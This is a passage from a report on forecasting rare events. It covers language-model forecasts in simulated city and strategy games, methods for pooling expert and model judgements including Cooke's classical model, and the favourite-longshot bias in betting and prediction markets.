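The main test of rare events uses Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. The researchers let 15 cities run without a mayor and paused each at two points. At each pause, they asked 24 models 25 yes-or-no questions for each of four periods, the next 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years, such as whether a nuclear meltdown would occur or two or more tornadoes would strike. Each model therefore answered 3,000 questions. The tail questions are the 940 about events with a true probability above zero and no higher than 5%.

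Every model overestimated the rare probabilities. The models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, or about 3 to 20 times the true mean of 1.5%. More capable models tended to overestimate less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between a model's mean forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The penalties below are logarithmic, in bits, and count only what a forecaster loses compared with someone who knows the true probability:

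| Forecaster | Extra penalty on tail questions |
|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.5, the best of the 24 models | 0.048 |
| Claude Fable, the highest on the capabilities index | 0.084 |
| Base rate from the other cities | 0.124 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, the worst of the 24 | 0.599 |

The constant 5% beat every model, but whoever chose it knew that no tail question had a higher probability. The base rate, which is how often the same event happened in the other cities, had no such advantage, and 16 of the models beat it. Performance is only loosely linked to capability, since the model at the top of the index did clearly worse than GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the models might do better with a higher setting.

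A second simulator, the strategy game FreeCiv, gave a similar result on 300 tail questions about events such as civil wars and captured cities. The models' mean forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true mean was 2%.

### Questions chosen by their answers

Lee and colleagues picked the tail questions because their true probabilities were low, and the models could not see everything that made them low. A model gets only a partial report, whereas the replays start from the complete saved world. The models' estimates could therefore be too high on these questions even if language models don't generally exaggerate small probabilities.

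A perfectly calibrated forecaster would overshoot under these conditions. Suppose 1,000 events look identical in the reports, but because of details the reports leave out, the true probability is 1% for 900 of them and 41% for the other 100. The average is 5%, so the best possible forecast is 5% for every event, which is too high for 900 of them.

| Set of questions | Number | Forecast | True mean |
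|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Tail only (true probability up to 5%) | 900 | 5% | 1% |
| Mid-range only (between 5% and 95%) | 100 | 5% | 41% |

On the tail questions this forecaster looks five times too high, and on the mid-range questions eight times too low.

The strategy game contains a real case of the second kind. Among its 750 mid-range questions, language-model forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, while the events' true probabilities averaged 43.6%. The choice of questions helps explain this ninefold gap. The set leaves out every event with a probability of 5% or less, and so most of the events for which a forecast of 4.9% would have been about right. Lee and colleagues also drew it to spread the true probabilities evenly, with an average of 50%. They warn that such figures describe the selected questions and are not independent evidence of miscalibration in ordinary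 use.

They also work out how far this kind of selection can mislead. If the report reveals nothing about an event's probability, the best forecast is the average probability across all worlds, q̄. Should the researchers then choose questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the expected squared error of that forecast is

1/12 + (q̄ − 1/2)².

Someone who answers 50% to every question has an expected error of 1/12, or 0.083. With q̄ = 20%, the best possible forecaster has an error of 0.173, more than twice as large.

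The base rates give a rough idea of how much of the overshoot comes from selection. In the strategy game, a question's base rate is the mean true probability of matching questions in the other games, so it should be about right on average across all the candidate questions. On the tail set, the base rates average 17% and the models' forecasts average 21%, while the true mean is 2%. A sensible forecaster who knew only how such games usually go would therefore overshoot by 15 percentage points, which is most of the models' 19-point overshoot.

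Selection doesn't fully explain the models' errors. On the mid-range questions, where the true probabilities average 50%, the base rate averages 48% and the models' forecasts average only 31%. On 50 nearly certain events, every model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The models' forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities (0.19 on the mid-range set). The nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were simply those that gave low forecasts for everything.

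The city simulator could support a fairer test. The researchers asked all 25 questions about every city before sorting them by true probability, so an analyst could instead group all 3,000 city-question pairs by forecast and check calibration that way, including on the 826 events that never happened in any replay. A calibrated model would pass this test even with details missing from the reports.

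### What the prompt changed

Selection can't explain one result from the city simulator, because Lee and colleagues gave eight models the same questions about five cities, with the same reports, and varied only the number of questions per prompt.

| Questions per prompt | Average overshoot on tail questions | Extra penalty, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 points | 0.241 |
| 4 | 9.6 points | 0.137 |
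| 50 | 7.2 points | 0.100 |

Putting 50 questions in a prompt instead of one roughly halved the overshoot. The true probabilities and the missing information did not change, so about half of the overshoot with single questions came from how the questions were asked. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65, which suggests that the models lowered their forecasts without becoming much better at telling more likely events from less likely ones.

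Part of the cause was that GPT-5 Mini copied an example value from the prompt, which showed the required answer format with 0.65 and 0.03. The model answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the single-question prompts, but to only 1.9% when there were two questions. If a quarter of the answers to rare-event questions are 65%, they alone add about 16 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, much as careless answers of 50% raise the mean in surveys of people. But leaving out every answer of 0.65 lowers the single-question penalty only from 0.241 to 0.208, so copying explains a minority of the difference.

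Longer prompts helped with some kinds of question and hurt with others. In the strategy game, moving from single questions to groups cut the penalty on rare events from 0.556 to 0.332 bits, but forecasts of nearly certain events got worse. On 231 mid-range questions common to both versions, the mean forecast fell from 42% to 33%, further below the true mean of 49%. The two runs also differed in date and in some technical details, but a general lowering of forecasts explains the pattern better than an improved grasp of rare events. The survey of the public also raises the suspicion that a new format can lower answers without giving anyone a better idea of the risk.

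Ignorance of the game's rules doesn't obviously explain the rest. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 statements about how the city simulator works. After allowing for general capability, knowing more about the simulator correlated with better mid-range forecasts (0.59), but hardly with better forecasts of rare events (0.12). This evidence is weak because the sample included only 24 models.

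The direction of the error also depends on what the question asks for. When the models gave ranges for quantities in the strategy game, such as the number of cities captured, they set the upper end too low. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, rather than at most 25%. For historical measles outbreaks in the United States, outcomes exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks, although the researchers had chosen sizeable outbreaks that had not yet peaked, which made high outcomes more likely. So a model can overstate the chance of a named disaster and still understate how large a growing quantity will become. Either error could affect forecasts of AI catastrophe, depending on whether the question names an outcome or asks for a number of deaths.

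### Pooling several models

Averaging the forecasts of several language models can't cancel out their errors if they all overestimate. Suppose five models answer 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 30% for an event with a true probability of 1.5%. The arithmetic mean is 15%, the median 12% and the geometric mean of odds 12.8%. All three are at least eight times too high, and no average of these answers could be below 5%.

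That limit applies to each question separately. If models overshoot on different questions, the geometric mean can do better on average than any of them. Say one model gives 9% and 1% for two events, and another gives 1% and 9%. Each model averages 5% across the events. The arithmetic mean of the two models is also 5% for each event, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1%. Models with similar training probably share many errors, so the gain is likely to be smaller in practice.

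Extremizing the five models' 12.8% can bring it below 5%, but only with some factors and reference points:

| Adjustment to the geometric mean of odds | Result |
|---|---|
| Away from 50%, factor 1.5 | 5.3% |
| Away from 50%, factor 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Away from 50%, factor 3 | 0.3% |
| Away from a base rate of 1%, factor 1.5 | 36% |
| Towards a base rate of 1%, factor 0.15 | 1.5% |

Extremizing the pool away from 50% by a factor of 2.2 nearly removes the error, but a factor of 3 leaves the forecast five times too low. Pulling the pool most of the way back to a base rate of 1% works as well as the factor of 2.2, but it assumes the opposite cause of the error. Extremizing from 50% assumes the models are too cautious, while pulling toward the base rate assumes their departure from it is mostly noise, and a single event can't show which assumption is right.

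The two diagnoses differ on other questions. The mid-range forecasts averaged 4.9% for events whose true probabilities averaged 43.6%. Pushing 4.9% away from 50% by a factor of 2.2 would lower it to about 0.15%, even further below the true average. An analyst who tuned the factor only on tail questions would not see this error, because selecting those questions had already removed the likelier events. The analyst has to tune the factor on questions chosen without looking at their true probabilities.

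Language models have an advantage over human panellists in that an analyst can measure some of the noise in their forecasts by asking again. Lee and colleagues did this with 100 of the strategy game's questions, telling each model that no new information had arrived. The answers moved by 2.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 repeated its first answer 96% of the time, while Kimi K2's answers moved by 8.1 points on average. These figures probably understate the noise, because the models could see their earlier answers. Asking in fresh conversations with differently worded prompts would measure the noise better and show how much forecasts depend on the wording.

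Cheap repetition creates a problem for mixed panels. Suppose an analyst adds a language model that answers 5% to the earlier panel of five people, whose forecasts of AI catastrophe ran from 0.01% to 20%:

| | People only | With one model answer | With twenty model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Median | 0.4% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.2% |

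The twenty answers provide hardly more evidence than the first, yet they raise the median more than twelvefold. The arithmetic mean barely moves, but only because 5% happens to be close to it. Averaging a model's repeated answers and counting the result as one forecast removes the incentive to fill the panel with copies. Different models trained on much the same text may also need to be combined into one forecast, particularly if that text included the published forecasts of people already on the panel.

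## Expert elicitation for other rare hazards

Analysts who study volcanoes, nuclear reactors and ice sheets have long had to pool expert judgement on events they can't observe repeatedly. Their experts usually give a distribution for a quantity, such as the sea-level rise from melting ice, instead of one probability for a yes-or-no event. The chance of a disaster is then the share of the pooled distribution beyond some threshold, so it depends heavily on how the analyst combines the experts' tails.

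The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists its main applications, which include nuclear safety studies for the European Union and the United States in the 1990s, assessments of the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018, and forecasts of how ice sheets will affect sea level.

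### Cooke's classical model

Besides the questions about the hazard, each expert answers calibration questions, usually ten or more. These come from the expert's own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. In one American study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

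For every question, the expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If these are right, 5% of the true answers will fall below the first number, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% above the last. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit this pattern. As Calleo (2026) explains in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the analyst first computes

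T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of questions, pₖ is the share of answers that should fall in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. It is close to 1 when the shares match and close to 0 when they are far apart.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If bin k covers a share rₖ of that range, then

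information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

averaged over the questions. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight at all. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the pool itself the best score. The pooled distribution is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

Here are two invented experts who answer ten questions, each with a range from 0 to 100:

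| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Weight before any cutoff | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Expert B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which doubles the information score. But B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true answers and contained only four, so B's calibration score is about 460 times lower than A's. Calibration scores usually affect the experts' weights much more than information scores do.

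The model provides very little information about probabilities of one in a thousand. Experts don't state a 99.9th percentile, so the calibration questions can't test one. To fill in the tail, the analyst typically spreads the last 5% of probability evenly between the 95th percentile and the end of the range. Expert A's distribution then has a 1.7% chance of exceeding 90 and no chance of exceeding 100. The zero comes from the analyst's 10% margin and may not reflect what the expert believes.

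### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The performance-weighted pool scored better in 32 of them on the same calibration questions that were used to set the weights.

This comparison is circular, as Robert Clemen pointed out in 2008. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the scoring measure may also favour Cooke's method, because the weights are computed from the same product of calibration and information. Clemen instead removed one question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and tested the pool on the missing question. Performance weights then won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Of two later analyses by other researchers,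 one found a significant advantage across 28 studies and the other found none across a larger set of 40.

Cooke replied that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. He gave the example of a coin that one expert thinks has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks has a 20% chance. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have the same weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the tail we removed drops to 32%. Repeating this for each of ten tosses makes the pool's likelihood almost 90 times lower, although neither expert is better than the other.

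Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 studies.

| Test | Studies | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions set and test the weights | 33 | 32 |
| One question removed at a time (Clemen) | 14 | 9 |
| 80% set the weights, 20% test them | 33 | 26 |
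| The same test, extended | 49 | 42 |

If the weights made no difference, the chance of 42 or more wins would be about one in five million. So circularity does not explain all of the advantage. In the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pool typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equal-weight pool on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out questions.

On held-out questions in the 49 studies, performance weights had a slightly worse average calibration score (0.43 against 0.54), and they won because their distributions were narrower. A narrow distribution is useful to someone who wants a good central range, but it can understate the chance of a rare hazard. The held-out questions are a weak check on this, since a study with ten calibration questions holds out only two at a time, and two questions can hardly reveal that a tail is too thin.

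There is better evidence that experts really differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues took 49 studies and shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences in score were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

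Even so, the weights in a particular study can be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When the researchers held out three questions at a time, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of those eight received all the weight in some splits and none in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that these tests validate the method, not any one set of weights. In the earlier panel of five forecasters, whose answers ran from 0.01% to 20%, such instability could change the pooled probability of AI catastrophe by a factor of 2,000.

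More recently, Calleo pointed out that the calibration score treats the questions as independent, but one study of political violence asked 21 closely related ones, including the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. A worldwide surge in attacks would push many answers into the same bin and give a good expert a very low score. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions were worth about 11 independent ones, or between 8 and 15 under other assumptions. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, yet the model gave one of them 98% of the weight. Correcting for the overlap raised the scores, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

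The cutoff itself may reduce accuracy. In Calleo's simulations, weighting all the experts by their scores reduced the error on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimized cutoff added, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and results ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights. A risk analyst who prefers performance weights should probably give every expert on the panel some weight.

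### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Whatever the weights, the analyst can average the experts' distributions in two ways. The linear pool, which Cooke's model uses, averages the experts' probabilities of exceeding a chosen value, such as 4 metres. Quantile averaging averages the values the experts gave for a chosen percentile. For example, if two experts' 95th percentiles are 2 and 4 metres, the pooled 95th percentile with equal weights is 3 metres.

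Suppose two experts give normal distributions with a variance of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2. Averaging their quantiles produces a normal distribution centred on 1 with the same variance. Averaging their probabilities produces a distribution with a single flat peak at 1 and a variance of 2, because their disagreement adds to the uncertainty each expressed.

| Chance of exceeding | Expert centred on 0 | Expert centred on 2 | Probabilities averaged | Quantiles averaged |
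|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 26% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| 6 | 0.0000001% | 0.003% | 0.0016% | 0.00003% |

The two methods agree on the mean and differ modestly near the centre, but they differ by a factor of eight at 4 and by a factor of 55 at 6. In the tail, the average of the probabilities is about half the more worried expert's probability, much as the 20% answer dominated the arithmetic mean of the panel of five. Averaging quantiles behaves more like geometric pooling. In this example, it gives exactly the same distribution as a geometric pool of the two density curves, while the geometric mean of odds, applied only to the two probabilities of exceeding 4, gives 0.09%.

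Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) make the case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They prove that the quantile average always has a lower variance than the probability average, and they test both methods on professional forecasts of American economic growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better both when the probability average was too wide and when it was too narrow. *Forecast combinations* attributes part of this to the shape of the quantile average, which has less probability in the tails and more in the shoulders on either side of the centre.

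Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, shows that a linear pool worsens calibration when the experts are well calibrated but can improve it when they are overconfident. In Hora's data, most of the improvement came from the first five or six experts.

Experts on hazards seem to be overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, ran the calibration test on both kinds of pool in the 49 studies. The quantile average failed at the 5% level in 28 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in only 2. On the ground-beef question, the experts' medians averaged 533, while the linear pool's median was close to the true value of 200.

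Cooke and colleagues also give a simple example of how quantile averaging goes wrong. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The pooled range is as narrow as each expert's, and it stays that narrow however far apart the two ranges are.

Averaging quantiles works better on the economists' data, while averaging probabilities works better on the hazard data. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) find mixed results in other fields too, and propose a compromise between the two methods that averages along a slanted line. Ideally, the analyst sets the slant using past outcomes, but these aren't available for a rare hazard.

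Without such outcomes, the choice of pooling method depends on why the experts disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend averaging quantiles when the forecasts are noisy versions of one underlying distribution, and averaging probabilities (the linear pool) when they represent different ways the world might be. They tested this advice on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Some models assumed that immunity lasts, and others that it fades, so people could be reinfected. The linear pool kept the fading-immunity models' high peak at 1,500 to 2,000 cases, while the quantile average moved it to between 1,000 and 1,500. The linear pool was more accurate for 84% of the simulated outcomes. When the models differed only by scatter around the true transmission rate, quantile averaging predicted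 the size of the largest weekly peak more accurately for 71% of outcomes.

Averaging probabilities when quantiles should be averaged will exaggerate extreme events, and the opposite mistake will understate them. Disagreement about AI catastrophe looks more like the dispute over immunity, because many forecasters hold rival views of how advanced AI systems will behave. That favours averaging probabilities, at least for the part of the spread that isn't noise. In most surveys on AI catastrophe, though, each forecaster gives a single probability for a yes-or-no question, which leaves no quantiles to average. The choice would arise if forecasters gave a distribution for the number of deaths or the year of an event.

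### Calibration questions for AI

The hazard studies suggest caution in choosing experts by their credentials. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies failed the calibration test at the 5% level, although all had been vetted to some degree. Overlapping questions may make this figure too high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts who had at least two years in a relevant job or three research contributions. These entry rules are sensible, but they don't show who can judge a probability.

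Scoring the experts on AI catastrophe would require calibration questions about events with similar causes. Such questions are scarce, though how scarce depends on the type of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident records, whereas experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have never occurred. Takeover by an AI system has even less of a record.

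Recent elicitations on AI harm have focused on cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task a hypothetical model could solve, then asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop and deploy malware. In two rounds with discussion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. An analyst could use Cooke's method to score ranges like these if some of the true values were known.

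No published elicitation on AI harm seems to have weighted human experts by their answers to calibration questions. The closest work may be Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who use panels of language models instead of people to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They test the panels on related quantities whose values can be verified, reasoning that a panel that fails there deserves little trust on quantities nobody can observe. Passing this test is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

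Researchers could identify forecasters whose ranges are far too narrow by asking calibration questions about next year's benchmark scores, AI spending or reported incidents. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether an AI system would try to seize power, and the classical model could still give that person nearly all the weight.

The outcomes would also share a cause, the pace of AI progress. If progress were unexpectedly fast, benchmark scores, spending and incidents might all exceed most experts' 95th percentiles in the same year, and the experts who had expected rapid progress would score highest. Adding questions would therefore have limited benefit. By Calleo's calculation, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

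## Betting and prediction markets: prices of unlikely outcomes

A market price is also a pooled forecast. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 5 cents, news reports will usually give the event a 5% chance. The amounts traders bet determine the weights, rather than a pooling rule chosen by an analyst. How this weighting affects prices near zero depends on how the market matches bets and how much each person stakes.

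### How a price combines beliefs

Most racetracks use parimutuel betting, in which all the bets on a race go into one pool. The track and the state take a cut, and the people who backed the winner divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. Suppose bettors put $100 of a $10,000 pool on one horse, and the cut is 13%. If that horse wins, each dollar bet on it returns $87. The horse's 1% share of the pool serves as the crowd's probability that it will win.

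An exchange matches people who want opposite sides of a bet. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes how this works on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. In May 2025, traders could bet on whether monthly US inflation for April would exceed 0.3%. They could buy Yes at once for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could offer 30 cents for Yes and wait for another trader to take No at 70. Kalshi calls a person who posts an offer a maker and a person who accepts one a taker. The last trade had been at 28 cents, so a reporter could have quoted either 28% or 32%. Kalshi's prices are whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99, so no price can represent a probability of 0.1%.

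Suppose the five forecasters from the earlier panel, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, trade a contract on it. They have equal budgets, and we assume for now that the winners will collect their money.

| What each person does | Price |
|---|---|
| Trades exactly one contract | 0.4% |
| Follows the Kelly rule | 4.7% |
| Puts the whole budget on the side that looks underpriced | 20% |

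If everyone trades one contract, the market balances with two people on each side, and the price settles at the median. Bettors who follow the Kelly rule instead maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. At a price p, a Kelly bettor who believes the probability is q buys a number of Yes contracts proportional to q − p, or buys No if q − p is negative. Purchases of Yes and No match when p is the arithmetic mean of the beliefs weighted by wealth, so a market of Kelly bettors is a linear pool.

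The blog post *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities* derives a price of 66.7% for two Kelly bettors who believe 80% and 40%, instead of the 60% average, and presents the gap as a bias that rational traders would produce. But it assumes the two stakes must be equal. At 66.7 cents, equal stakes buy twice as many No contracts as Yes contracts, so the market wouldn't balance.

The last row of the table follows a model by Manski (2006), in which traders care only about expected profit and stake everything. If each person has $100, the four less worried people together buy 500 No contracts at 80 cents, and the fifth buys 500 Yes contracts at 20 cents. The price has risen to the highest belief on the panel. Bürgi and colleagues note that in this model, a price p is compatible with any average belief from p² to 2p − p². For a price of 1 cent, that range is 0.01% to 1.99%.

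### From racetracks to exchanges

Researchers have known since the 1940s that longshots (bets on unlikely outcomes) tend to be bad value. Griffith (1949), in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, studied 1,386 races from 1947 and grouped the horses by their odds. If the odds are right, the number of winners in a group times the payout per dollar should equal the number of horses, after an allowance for the track's cut. Griffith found that horses with less than about a 16% chance won less often than their odds implied, while those with a better chance won more often. In races from August 1934, the crossover came at 18%.

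This pattern is called the favourite-longshot bias, and later studies of racing have found it repeatedly. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) reports that a bet on a horse at even odds returns 85 cents on the dollar on average, while bets on longshots return far less. Part of this gap may be specific to racetracks, since a track can mislead bettors by publishing predicted odds that overstate longshots' chances.

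Disagreement among bettors can also produce the bias by itself in a parimutuel pool. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) explain the mechanism with a two-horse race in an earlier version of the Kalshi study. The effect is larger for rare outcomes. Suppose bettors' beliefs about an outsider's chance of winning are spread evenly from 0% to 2%, and the average of 1% is correct. Each person bets $1, either on the outsider or against it. The outsider's share of the pool settles at 1.96%, because 1.96% of bettors think its chance is higher than that and bet on it. Its odds then imply nearly twice its true chance.

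Early prediction exchanges seemed to do better. Berg and Rietz (2019) found no favourite-longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange. Page and Clemen (2013) found it on the exchange Intrade, but only in contracts well over ten days from closing.

### The cheapest contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. For each contract, they took the last trade before closing and earlier prices at 24-hour intervals, going back up to ten days. Counting the Yes and No sides separately gave 313,972 prices, about two-thirds of which were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

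People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss means the contracts cost two and a half times what their winning frequency justified. A straight line fitted to all the Yes contracts implies that those priced at 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time, and those at 95 cents about 96.5%. The line can't be used for the cheapest contracts because it gives a negative winning frequency at 1 cent.

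The average return on all contracts was about −20%, even though one trader's loss is another's gain (apart from fees), because the average weights every contract equally. When a 5-cent contract loses, its buyer's return is −100%, while the trader on the other side gains only 5 cents on a 95-cent stake, or about 5%.

Takers lost 31.5% on average after fees, and makers lost 9.6%. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%, but those who bought at 10 cents or less lost money. Makers did better than takers partly because they bought fewer of the cheap contracts. The bias was present every year and in both thinly and heavily traded markets, although it may have been weakening by 2025.

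If a price of 5% overstated a risk by a factor of two and a half, the true risk would be 2%. This correction is substantial, but much smaller than the gap between the panel's three possible prices.

### The same trades, counted three ways

The largest study of the bias on Polymarket, an exchange that runs on a public blockchain, comes from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. It covers 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Polymarket often lists several contracts under one event, such as one for each candidate in an election, and the return on purchases below 10 cents depends on how the researchers average them:

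| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Longshots had worse returns in events with many contracts, which is why their average return is negative across contracts but positive across events. Returns were worse still in the events where traders spent the most money on longshots.

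The cheap contracts in the first row lost money on average, even though they won slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points. This can happen if one contract costs 1 cent and never wins, while another costs 9 cents and wins 11% of the time. Their average price implies a 5% chance of winning, and they win 5.5% of the time on average, but their returns are −100% and +22%, which average −39%. A loss on cheap contracts therefore doesn't prove that their prices were too high as probabilities. That depends on whether we care about errors in percentage points or in proportion to the price, and for tiny risks proportional errors matter more.

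The subject of the contract matters as well:

| Category | Return below 10 cents, each contract equal | Return below 10 cents, each dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Technology | −21% | −19% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |

A contract on an AI disaster would probably belong under technology or politics, where longshots lost money by both measures. A loss of 20% means the price was about 1.25 times the winning frequency. But the table covers contracts priced from a fraction of a cent up to 10 cents, so we can't assume the same correction applies to a risk of one in a thousand.

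### Subject, time and trade size

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, uses 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to ask when prices are too close to 50% and when they are too extreme. The method fits a line through the log odds:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the price.

Ignoring the constant a, a slope b of 1 means the prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which is the usual favourite-longshot bias. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme and longshots are too cheap. Correcting a price with this slope is the same as extremizing it by a factor of b.

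These are some of the slopes for Kalshi, by the time left until the market closed:

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 24 to 48 hours | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

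Prices are generally more compressed toward 50% when the outcome is further away in time. Political prices are too close to 50% at nearly every time horizon. Polymarket's political prices are also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.31. Weather prices are too extreme in the last two days before the outcome, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts.

On Kalshi, prices were less well calibrated in larger political trades, with a slope of 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than a hundred. Le suggests that wealthy partisans betting on opposite sides offset each other and keep the price near 50%. The difference on Polymarket was small enough to be due to chance, so the pattern may be specific to Kalshi.

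For a contract that has more than a month left before closing and is priced at 5 cents, the political slope gives a corrected probability of 0.6%, and the entertainment slope gives 5.6%. To correct the price of a contract on AI catastrophe, an analyst would first have to decide which of these subjects the contract resembles. If the price were below 5 cents, the correction would also be an extrapolation, because the main analysis excludes trades below 5 cents or above 95.

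The two Kalshi studies don't entirely agree. Bürgi and colleagues find the usual bias in weather contracts, and in politics their estimate of how the error changes with price is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Bürgi and colleagues count each contract once a day and include prices down to 1 cent, whereas Le's slopes give more weight to heavy trading at middling prices. On Polymarket, changing the weighting turned a 25% loss on weather longshots into a 25% gain.

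*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examines bets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Two days before the temperature peaked, contracts priced at up to 10 cents were too expensive by about 0.9 percentage points. Three to nine hours before the peak, they were slightly too cheap. The error was larger for contracts priced at 75 to 95 cents six hours before the peak, which won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

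Qiu and Qiu also tested a simple strategy, betting against every longshot 30 to 48 hours ahead. It won 97.8% of its bets but still lost 0.2% after fees, because the few losses were so large. Winning nearly every bet is therefore poor evidence that longshots were overpriced.

### What could cause the bias

The explanations imply different patterns in who loses money and when. If traders exaggerate small chances, both makers, who post offers, and takers, who accept them, should lose money on longshots, even without fees and close to the deadline. Bürgi and colleagues included this exaggeration in a model of Kalshi. In the model, traders' beliefs are scattered around an average that lies a fraction β of the way from the true probability to 50%. Each trader then posts an offer or accepts one, whichever seems more profitable.

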